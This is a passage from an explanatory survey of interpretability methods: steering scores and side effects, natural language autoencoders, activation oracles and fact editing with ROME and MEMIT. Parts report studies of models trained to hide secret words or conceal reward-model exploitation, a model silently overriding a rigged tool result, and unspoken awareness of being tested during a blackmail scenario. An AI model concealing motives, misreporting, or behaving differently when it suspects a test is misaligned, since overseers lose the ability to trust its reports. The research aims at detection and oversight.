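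| Group of traits | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| General style and personality | 21.4 | 11.3 |
| Behaviour as a therapist | 18.4 | 11.6 |
| Behaviour as a primary school teacher | 8.1 | 3.7 |
| Work as an agent | 3.8 | 2.4 |

Many of the small gains occur because the model already shows the trait. All nine agent traits, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, scored at least 70 without steering, which left little room to rise. Zeng and colleagues classed a trait as steerable if it started below 70 and rose by at least 10 points. By this definition, 28 traits were steerable in Qwen3-8B and 18 in gpt-oss-20b. The largest gains were for traits that the models' training discourages, such as exaggeration, rudeness and making things up. Steering therefore works best for moving a model away from its usual behaviour, but developers often want the opposite.

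gpt-oss-20b assigned these scores, including those for its own replies. *PERSONA* (2026), a separate study of personality traits, used three judge models from different organisations. Scores from all three showed that trait expression rises with steering strength and that traits favoured by training soon reach a ceiling. Zeng and colleagues did not test random vectors of the same length, so part of the measured gain could be a general effect of disturbing the model.

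### Scoring steered text

A trait score alone would reward a model that repeats one word forever. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, therefore has a judge model rate each text from 0 to 2 on three scales: whether it includes the concept (C), whether it follows the user's instruction (I), and whether it is fluent (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

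Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2. If any rating is 0, the score is 0.

| Text | C | I | F | Ordinary mean | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Moderate steering | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| Excessive steering | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same ordinary mean, although the first text does not mention the concept. With the harmonic mean, a high rating on one scale cannot make up for failure on another.

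The result also depends on how researchers choose the strength. AxBench originally used one strength for all SAE features. Jørgensen and Hansen expected different features to need different strengths, so they tried 20 strengths for each feature and had the model respond to 20 instructions at each strength. They used some of the instructions to choose the best strength and reported its score on the others. Choosing and scoring on the same instructions would have favoured strengths that did well by luck.

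### The cost of stronger steering

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured the benefit and the damage separately. For each prompt they took two prepared answers, one that expresses the concept and one that expresses its opposite. Let P₊ and P₋ be the probabilities that the model gives to these answers. Then

preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log[(P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)]

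Preference measures which of the two answers the model favours. Utility measures how likely the model is to give either of them, which indicates whether it can still do the task. Suppose a model asked for a restaurant review gives a positive review a probability of 0.3 and a negative one 0.1. Preference is log 3 = 1.1 and utility is log(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.4. If strong steering changes the probabilities to 0.04 and 0.001, preference rises to 3.7, but utility falls to −3.2. The model now strongly favours the positive review over the negative one, but will probably write something else.

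In tests on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, preference at first rose roughly in proportion to steering strength, then levelled off. Utility was highest with almost no steering and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction. Xu and colleagues found curves of the same shape when they changed weights instead of adding a vector, so the trade-off also occurs outside activation steering.

Their explanation is that the activations a model computes on ordinary text occupy a small region of the space, and its later layers have learned to process only activations from that region. Adding more and more of a vector moves the activation along a straight line, which eventually leaves the region. They represent the damage by a number D, which is near 1 close to the region and approaches 0 far from it:

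D(m) = [1 + (m − m₀)² / L]^(−p)

preference = (a m + b) D(m) + c

utility = d D(m) + g

Here m is the strength, m₀ is the strength at which the line meets the region, and L and p determine how quickly the damage sets in. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The vector raises preference directly, through the term a m, but affects utility only through D. Taking a = 1, d = 4, L = 100, p = 1 and zero for the remaining constants gives these values:

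| Strength m | D | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 5 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.8 |

A little steering costs almost nothing, while doubling the strength from 10 to 20 damages the text and even weakens the concept.

The formulas accounted for more than 95 percent of the variation in most experiments, so the trade-off is regular enough to predict. The fit is weaker evidence for the explanation, because curves with this many adjustable constants can fit many smooth shapes, and fitting them does not involve measuring how far an activation is from the normal region. The measure of utility is also narrow, because a good review scores lower if it is worded differently.

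The analysis led Xu and colleagues to a better method, which trains a vector to increase preference while keeping both prepared answers likely, rather than computing one by subtracting averages. On ten AxBench concepts, it gave Gemma-2-9B an average steering score of 1.65, compared with 1.06 for a difference of means and 1.56 for the best earlier way of training a vector. On Qwen2.5-7B, it scored only slightly higher than that earlier training method.

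### Variation between prompts and concepts

Steering can work on average and still fail on many prompts. Braun and colleagues measured this in Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each set about a different behaviour. They measured how much steering changed the logit difference between the answer that shows the behaviour and the one that does not. The average change was in the intended direction, but steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3 percent for the behaviour that was easiest to steer to 50 percent for the hardest. The earlier study *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) also found many behaviours for which steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. Part of the variation in that study came from irrelevant features of the questions, even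 though the researchers had balanced the training examples to prevent this.

Braun and colleagues found two signs that a vector will work. The first is that the difference in activations points in a similar direction for each pair of examples. If the difference is (4, 0) for one pair and (−2, 0) for another, the mean is (1, 0), which points the wrong way for the second pair. The second sign is that the activations with and without the behaviour form two groups along the vector, with little overlap. Researchers can check for both signs before steering. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction is too simple to represent the behaviour.

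Results from Xu and colleagues suggest that steering can also fail because of how the vector is built. On a test of psychopathic tendencies, the unsteered Gemma-2-9B chose the target answer 50 percent of the time. Steering with a difference of means raised this only to 53 percent. Trained vectors at the same layer raised it to between 97 and 99 percent, so that layer did have a direction that controlled the answers, but the difference of means was not it.

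Some kinds of concept are harder to steer than others. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering towards personality traits scored 90.8, slightly better than the 87.9 for prompting the same kind of model. Steering towards imitating public figures scored only 51.4, compared with 88.7 for prompting. The paper's explanation is that a vector can strengthen a general tendency but has difficulty supplying the many facts needed to imitate a particular person.

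### Side effects

Even a vector that works on every prompt can unintentionally change other behaviours. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim et al., 2026) studied 67 behaviours, ranging from brevity to admitting uncertainty, in three open models. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of these behaviours responded reliably to their own vector. For each of those, the researchers generated text at five steering strengths, all low enough to keep the text readable, and a judge model scored the text on all 67 behaviours.

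Steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average. A typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007, so the side effects do not come just from disturbing the model. About 64 percent of the variation in the effects followed a single pattern, in which the model became either more elaborate or more terse. Many vectors with different names therefore partly control how much the model explains. However, the scores depend on the judge model. A second judge model agreed closely with the first, but blind human ratings confirmed the first judge's ordering for only four of the fifteen behaviours checked.

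Siu and colleagues looked for safety-related side effects of steering. Reasoning ability hardly changed, but social behaviours such as sycophancy changed a lot. Steering models to make fewer false statements sometimes also shifted their political views, to the left in Gemma-2-2B and to the right in Llama-3.1-8B. Side effects measured in one model therefore don't reliably predict those in another.

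Combining vectors creates further problems. Zeng and colleagues added every pair of 19 general trait vectors to Qwen3-8B at full strength. In 64 of the 171 pairs both traits remained strong, and in 67 one trait suppressed the other. In the remaining 40, all of which combined two traits that the model did not show without steering, both scores fell by more than 20 points. Two large pushes at the same layer may take the activation too far from its normal region, as Xu and colleagues' account would predict, but Zeng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

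A common way to predict side effects is to compare steering vectors, assuming that vectors with similar directions have similar effects. Ong and colleagues found that this works poorly. Cosine similarity explained at most 19 percent of the variation in side effects, and the best of five variants explained 23 percent. One reason is that side effects are often asymmetric, which cosine similarity cannot capture. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

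Their alternative follows the vector through the model. From ordinary text, they learn a matrix W that predicts activations at a later layer from those at the steering layer, and they train a probe with direction r for each behaviour. The forecast for the effect of vector v on that behaviour is

predicted effect = (W v) · r

This forecast can be made without generating any steered text. Among the side effects it ranked as largest, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68 to 78 percent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common direction. It was less useful for predicting how large the side effects would be. How easily a behaviour changes under other vectors better predicted which side effects would be largest, but measuring this requires steering the model.

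## Describing activations in words and editing the description

A researcher usually needs many examples of a behaviour to build a steering vector, and has to work out what an SAE feature stands for before using it. A natural language autoencoder translates an activation into English, and English back into an activation. A researcher can read the text to learn what the activation represents, or edit it to change what the model writes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method.

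### Training the two halves

The *verbalizer* is a copy of the model under study. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector, and the program inserts the activation where one token's embedding would normally go. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages. The *reconstructor* is a second copy, cut off after the layer from which the activation came. It reads only the description and predicts the activation. Training minimises the squared distance between the two:

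L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, scaled to length 1, z is the verbalizer's description of it, and R(z) is the reconstructor's prediction. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Always predicting the mean activation h̄ gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives an FVE of 1. If predicting the mean gives an average error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

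An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense because it has never been given an activation from a later layer in place of an embedding. Training therefore begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read texts cut off at random points and summarised what a model would need to keep track of to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations at the end of each text, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. The warm start brings the FVE to about 0.3 to 0.4.

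Reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely, then replaces the summaries. The verbalizer samples descriptions of each activation and gets a higher reward for those that lead to a smaller reconstruction error. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its warm-start style. For three Claude models, the FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. The method takes a lot of computation. Reinforcement learning for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs, and the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens per activation.

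Nothing in the loss requires the description to be readable or true, so training could produce a private code between the two halves. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers produced garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code in the finished versions by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

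### Explaining an unexpected output

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the switch. Across five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions referred to the language of the answer long before the model used it, and hardly ever to other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

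In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out 491 while reading the question and relied on that result. An attribution graph supported this account. Features for "ends with 91" were active on the original problem, and the model drew more strongly on its own earlier answer than on the tool's. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers interpreted this as the model noticing the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive.

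In both cases the descriptions suggested a cause and other evidence confirmed it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) questions how much the descriptions contributed. It examined four of the published investigations, including these two, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from an account of the behaviour alone.

### Editing the description

To steer with a description, the researcher changes some of its words, reconstructs an activation from each version and adds the difference to the model's own activation:

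Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

h′ = h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

The strength α is relative to the length of the activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and added the resulting vector at that token only. This worked about half the time, producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Some of the other completions were barely coherent.

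The choice of layer may be part of the problem. Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme when the researchers replaced the whole activation with the edited reconstruction. The same replacement consistently worked in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

Because the edited text contains the word "mouse", the vector may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a single prompt token and added the resulting vector at that token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than with a random vector. The researchers conclude that the description had captured the model's belief about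 the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) offers a weaker reading, in which the vector acts like an extra sentence in the prompt and the state affects the choice but need not be a belief. The behaviour is also fragile, and the researchers had difficulty reproducing it through Anthropic's public interface.

#### VERS

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) changed how a model reasons by editing descriptions of its activations. Reasoning models often stop partway through a solution to check it, typically writing "Wait". Vitenko trained an autoencoder for Qwen3-1.7B. The autoencoder's descriptions end with a prediction of what comes next. The "doubt edit" replaced this prediction with one that the model would double-check its work, and the "continue edit" replaced it with one that the model would go on to the next step. The table shows how often the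 next paragraph opened with doubt after a single edit at a paragraph break.

| Place of the edit | No edit | Random vector of equal length | Continue edit | Doubt edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before an ordinary paragraph | 8.8% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 35.1% |
| Before a "Wait" paragraph | 96.5% | 94.1% | 74.2% | 96.7% |

Each edit had its intended effect where an effect was possible. Vitenko then averaged the continue edits from 35 places in one solution into a fixed vector and added it at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens. On the GSM8K test, the model wrote 45.8 percent fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points. A prompt asking for concise solutions reduced tokens by 34.9 percent and accuracy by only 0.09 points. On competition problems, the vector reduced tokens by 14.1 percent but lowered accuracy by 7 points, perhaps because harder problems need more of the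 checks that it removes.

A single doubt edit had made the model doubt more, but averaging the doubt edits in the same way did not. Subtracting the continue vector did increase doubt. The wording of an edit therefore does not always predict what the vector will do when a program applies it repeatedly.

The verbalizer may not be necessary for this kind of control, but Vitenko did not test whether the reconstructor could produce an equally good vector from hand-written sentences. In one example, the verbalizer correctly recognised that the model had just found a contradiction, but it also quoted a sentence that was nowhere in the solution. This mistake should matter little for steering, because the invented sentence appears in both the original and the edited description, and most of its influence should cancel when one reconstruction is subtracted from the other. It could still mislead someone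 who reads the description as an explanation.

### False claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked descriptions from the Opus 4.6 verbalizer against the text the model was reading. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that 64 percent of claims about the theme were plausible, compared with 28 percent of claims about a named person or thing and 24 percent of claims about other details. Most false claims were related to the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, for instance, the verbalizer named a real chronicle that the passage did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

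These results led to some rules of thumb:

- Trust themes more than details.
- Give more weight to a claim that recurs at several nearby tokens.
- Check claims about the text against the text itself.
- Confirm anything important with another method.

Deleting a true claim from the description usually harms reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to be a reliable check on any single claim.

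Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found higher rates in the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, where the source text contradicted or failed to support between 76 and 93 percent of claims. Yet a judge model that saw only the description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time, so a description can be very informative even if most of its claims are unsupported. Some unsupported claims may also be true of the model, since a plan to rhyme with "rabbit", for example, would not appear in the text.

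When Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. They attribute part of the problem to the loss, which rewards a description only for improving the best single prediction of the activation. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and a description rules out the last two. The mean of the remaining two is still (0, 0), so the best single prediction is no better and the description gets no extra reward, even though it halved the possibilities. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards a description for narrowing the range of possible activations. On Gemma-3-12B, it reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78 to 61 percent, and the descriptions remained about as useful.

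Zhang and Turner tested how accurate a description must be for the activation to be reconstructed from it. They trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary summaries and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods. The first reached an FVE of 0.70 and the second 0.68, although only 0.7 percent of the second one's claims were plausible. Even after the warm start on ordinary summaries, the share of plausible claims fell from 21 to 7.6 percent during reinforcement learning. One possible reason is that reconstruction depends mostly on the passage about the last token. Claude almost always quoted that token correctly, even when told to write falsehoods.

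Šekrst and Geld argue that this weakness is built into the method, because a description only has to identify an activation for the reconstructor to reproduce it. Suppose a description states that an activation occurs on words such as "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor, so replacing the second with a false purpose might hardly change the score. An intervention could distinguish the true purpose from the false one, since suppressing a state that softens bad news should make the model's bad news blunter.

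### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Anyone can check a claim about the text by reading the text, but no similar record exists for checking a claim about what the model believes. Safety testers particularly want to know whether a model suspects it is being tested, because it may then behave better than in real use. In one simulated scenario, Opus 4.6 had a chance to blackmail an engineer and declined. Its written reasoning in that transcript never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

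Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions for 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response as showing test awareness if any description expressed awareness of a test. They then changed the conditions in three ways that should affect test awareness.

- **Tests and real use.** Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, gives rates of 16 percent on a test of destructive actions in coding, 26 percent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1 percent in ordinary conversations. The rate exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 tests, and on 7 of those the model never voiced any suspicion.
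- **Steering.** On all six tests they tried, adding a vector for being tested raised measured awareness, and subtracting it lowered measured awareness.
- **Realism.** Rewriting the prompts of eleven tests to look more like real requests lowered measured awareness or left it unchanged, although several of the differences were within the noise.

All three results went in the predicted direction, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the method can detect unspoken awareness. Šekrst and Geld object that an internal state representing only artificial wording or the format of a benchmark would produce the same results. The steering result is also the least independent of the three, since steering changes the activations that the verbalizer then describes. There is good evidence that the descriptions track some difference between tests and real use, but weaker evidence that this difference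 is a belief. The percentages also do not measure how often the model is suspicious. In the blackmail test, measured awareness was lower than the rate at which the model openly expressed suspicion, partly because a sample of 50 random tokens can miss the relevant passage.

### Models that answer questions about activations

A verbalizer describes whatever it finds, but a researcher often has a particular question. LatentQA is the task of answering such questions from activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to do this for a wide range of questions. The prompt contains the question and some placeholder tokens, and the program adds the activations under study to the oracle's own:

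h_i′ = h_i + ‖h_i‖ v_i / ‖v_i‖

Here v_i is an activation from the model under study and h_i is the oracle's activation at the i-th placeholder. This is the steering formula with α = 1, so the oracle has in effect learned to report what it is being steered with. It was trained on about a million examples, in which it answered questions about a system prompt, classified texts and predicted the words before or after the activations.

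One test of the oracles used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. An oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. However, a question can suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question shifted their oracles' scores by up to about 10 percent, and that false answers were harder to recognise than false claims in an unprompted description. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that miss particular concepts even when the activations contain them.

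Oracles are difficult to evaluate because they may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, a problem that *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks, the verbalizer could have obtained everything in its descriptions from the input text. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses text inversion deliberately. Its system first reconstructs the source text and then has a separate model answer from it, so a person can inspect the reconstruction. It recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist than the strongest alternative.

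Descriptions can reveal information that the text does not. For example, they can name secret words that do not appear in the text, which text inversion cannot easily explain. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalizers to twelve models trained to hide a word, and the descriptions named the word at 14 to 27 percent of positions. In a related test, Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. AI auditors without access to the training data identified the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with a natural language autoencoder, and in under 3 percent with other tools.

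Different tools can reveal different concepts in the same activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared an oracle's answers about activations with an autoencoder's descriptions of them and found that only a minority of the concepts appeared in both.

The advantage also disappeared when Karvonen, Ong and colleagues studied behaviours that nobody had deliberately trained into a model. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made this mistake in only one. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 transcripts of many such cases and asked whether a proposed edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Access to autoencoder descriptions, oracles or SAE features did not improve its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned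 both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

A secret learned in fine-tuning stands out in a description of the model's activations because it isn't in the prompt. An ordinary cause of the model's behavior is already in the prompt, so a reader needs to know which of the many things there made the difference. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues did not let Opus steer or patch the model, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result Opus was supposed to predict. Their result therefore applies to reading descriptions and doesn't show how much a researcher could learn by editing them.

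## Changing the weights

A steering vector changes a model's output only while a program keeps adding it. This makes steering easy to adjust or switch off, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without steering. A change to the weights stays in every copy of the model and needs no extra computation at each run, so it suits changes that should apply to every user, such as correcting an outdated fact or removing dangerous knowledge. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to remove dangerous knowledge, with the aim of making the removal persistent.

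Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scalpel and Brush* that some weight edits amount to steering with a built-in condition. If an edit changes a feed-forward neuron's fixed vector from d to d + v, the neuron adds an extra a × v to the residual stream, where a is its activation. The edit therefore steers the model along v whenever the neuron is active.

### Locating and rewriting a fact

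The best-known way to edit a fact is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues proposed in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). This locate-then-edit method first finds the layers that carry a fact, then changes weights there. For example, it could be used to change a model's completion of "Lionel Messi plays for" from "FC Barcelona" to "Inter Miami".

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find the layers. This is the form of activation patching that corrupts a prompt with random noise. In this example, the researcher adds noise to the embeddings of "Lionel Messi", then restores the clean activation at one token and layer to see how much of the right answer's probability returns. Restoring a single feed-forward block usually has too little effect to measure, so researchers restore about ten neighbouring layers together, which makes the location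 somewhat less precise.

Tracing typically finds two important places. One is at the last token of the prompt in late layers, where attention brings in the answer. The other is at the last token of the subject, in the feed-forward blocks of early to middle layers. Meng and colleagues interpreted these blocks as a memory that the model accesses when it processes a name.

On this view, the second weight matrix W of a feed-forward block stores pairs of keys and values. The key k is the list of neuron activations at the end of "Lionel Messi", and the value v = Wk is the vector the block adds to the residual stream. ROME uses gradient descent to find a new value v* that makes "Inter Miami" likely, then changes W so that the same key produces it:

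W′ = W + (v* − Wk) (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, so it records which keys are common. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*. Of all the changes to W that do this, ROME's has the smallest average squared effect on the block's output for ordinary text.

The change has rank one (it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row), so the edited block adds some multiple of the same vector, v* − Wk, on every input. Suppose k = (1, 1) and the two numbers in a key are uncorrelated across ordinary text. If they have the same average square, an input with key (1, 0) receives half of v* − Wk. If the average square of the first is nine times that of the second, it receives a tenth. The edit then depends mostly on the second number, which tends to be smaller in other texts.

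MEMIT, which members of the same group proposed later in 2022, edits many facts at once. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, give its update:

Δ = R Kᵀ (C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K are the keys of the edited facts, and the columns of R are the required changes in their values. C is scaled here by a constant that sets how strongly the method protects existing knowledge. MEMIT spreads the change over several neighbouring layers. It edits them from the lowest to the highest and recomputes the keys after each one, because changing a layer alters the activations in the next.

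### Testing an edit

Researchers usually test edits on CounterFact, a collection of false facts to insert into a model. They apply three tests:

- **Success.** Does the prompt used for the edit now produce the new answer?
- **Generalisation.** Do paraphrases of that prompt produce it too?
- **Specificity.** Do prompts about other subjects with the same original answer still produce that answer? After the Messi edit, for example, the model should still name Barcelona for the club's other players.

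A specificity score has to be compared with the score before the edit. The diffusion model LLaDA scored only 0.19 after Park and Jo's edits, but it had scored 0.18 beforehand because it already got most of the neighbouring facts wrong.

*The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) compared several methods on 120 CounterFact edits. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL. MEGA, the paper's own method, leaves the weights unchanged and steers activations whenever a detector classifies a prompt as being about an edited fact.

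| Method | Success | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| MEMIT | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| MEGA | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Fine-tuning did almost as well as ROME on the original prompts but almost always failed on paraphrases, so the fine-tuned model had mostly learned a particular wording. MEGA did at least as well as ROME on paraphrases and specificity, which suggests that persistence is a stronger reason to edit weights than accuracy.

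None of the methods reliably changed the model's answers about what follows from an edited fact. For example, a model edited to say that Messi plays for Inter Miami should also change its answer about which city his team is based in. On a second set of 120 edits, ROME inserted the new fact into GPT-2 XL 96 percent of the time but scored 22 percent and zero on two tests of multi-step reasoning. MEGA scored 28 and 45 percent on these tests but inserted the new fact only 80 percent of the time.

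### Hase and colleagues' challenge

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found evidence that causal tracing doesn't show where to edit a fact, although ROME's success had seemed to confirm that it does. The researchers traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completed correctly. For many of these facts, the tracing effect peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, yet both methods worked well. If tracing showed where to edit, those facts should have been harder to change.

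Hase and colleagues then edited each fact separately at layers throughout the model. For each fact and layer, they compared the strength of the tracing effect with how far the edit raised the probability of the new answer. At layer 6, which is in the range that editing methods normally target, the correlation was about −0.13, so facts that tracing located strongly at that layer were no easier to edit there. Across layers, the choice of layer explained about 95 percent of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results explained almost nothing more. They also found no useful relationship for MEMIT or for fine-tuning restricted to a few layers.

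One possible objection is that tracing restores a true answer after noise has removed it, whereas editing replaces a true answer with a false one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing tasks, including erasing a fact and making the model more confident of a fact. Tracing results helped predict an edit's success on only one task, the one most like tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the true answer despite noise on the subject. Even there, tracing results explained only about 3 percent more of the variation, and the choice of layer predicted success far better.

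They concluded that a better understanding of how a model works may not show how best to change it. Tracing may still be right about where information flows. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit at one layer can outweigh what another layer contributes. If layer 12 adds 3 to the score for "Barcelona", an edit at layer 6 that adds 10 to the score for "Miami" can change the answer without altering anything in layer 12. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but someone who overrides the fact with an edit does not have to find them all.

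### Editing diffusion language models

Park and Jo repeated the comparison in two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. These models start with a row of blank positions and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides, rather than writing from left to right. Park and Jo located facts by causal tracing, by multiplying activations by gradients, and by setting the outputs of feed-forward blocks to zero. In LLaDA, the rank correlation with causal tracing was 0.90 for the gradient method and 0.95 for the zeroing method. In Dream, it was 0.98 for both.

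Park and Jo then edited facts in every window of four neighbouring layers and compared the success rates with the tracing results. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits succeeded in the located layers but also in many later ones, where the tracing effect had already faded. Agreement among localization methods is therefore good evidence of where the model recalls a fact, but not of which layers are best to edit. For their main experiments, Park and Jo chose the layers by trying out edits.

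Tracing was a better guide to the token position. In both models, as in ordinary language models, edits worked best at the last token of the subject. Tracing was misleading only in the smaller DiffuGPT, where it peaked at the first token of the subject. Edits at that token had a success rate of 0.62, compared with 0.91 at the last.

Even an edit in the right place can fail because of how the model generates text. When the new answer was a single token, edits succeeded 92 percent of the time in LLaDA and 97 percent in Dream. With four tokens, the success rates fell to 27 and 34 percent, while the rate for Llama 3, a comparable left-to-right model, fell only from 98 to 89 percent. The editing method optimised the new value with all the answer's positions blank, but LLaDA and Dream fill those positions one at a time, so the edit was never fitted to the partly filled answers that occur during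 generation. After an edit meant to produce "trance", for example, the model might write "dance", getting the second token right but not the first.

Park and Jo corrected this by also fitting the edit to randomly chosen, partly filled answers. The success rate on four-token answers rose to 73 percent in LLaDA and 80 percent in Dream. The correction used more optimisation steps, but extra steps alone brought LLaDA to only 39 percent. Park and Jo edited the same layers as before, so the improvement came entirely from how they computed the edit.

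### Fine-tuning only the located layers

ROME can replace one fact with another, but a habit such as asking unnecessary questions depends on the whole context and has no single key to rewrite. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) tried to correct this habit by fine-tuning only the layers that produce it. For example, a user might ask an agent to ship the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which draft although there is only one. Four of the five models studied asked such questions on more than 80 percent of clear requests.

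A rule-based program, standing in for a human supervisor, marked each unnecessary question. Probes trained on these labels gave a direction in the model's activations. Changing the activation along this direction at the last token of the prompt turned 72 to 100 percent of unnecessary questions into correct actions at the best layer, depending on the model. Random directions changed at most one case in 74, so the probe's direction does affect whether the model asks or acts.

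To make the change permanent, they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small low-rank addition to them. They trained one version that could change only the layers around the located site and, for comparison, another with the same corrections and recipe but without this restriction. A successful edit had to reduce unnecessary questions while preserving necessary ones, such as asking which draft to ship when there are two.

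The researchers measured the benefit as the reduction in a simulated supervisor's burden:

burden = (episodes watched + 2 × interventions) / all episodes

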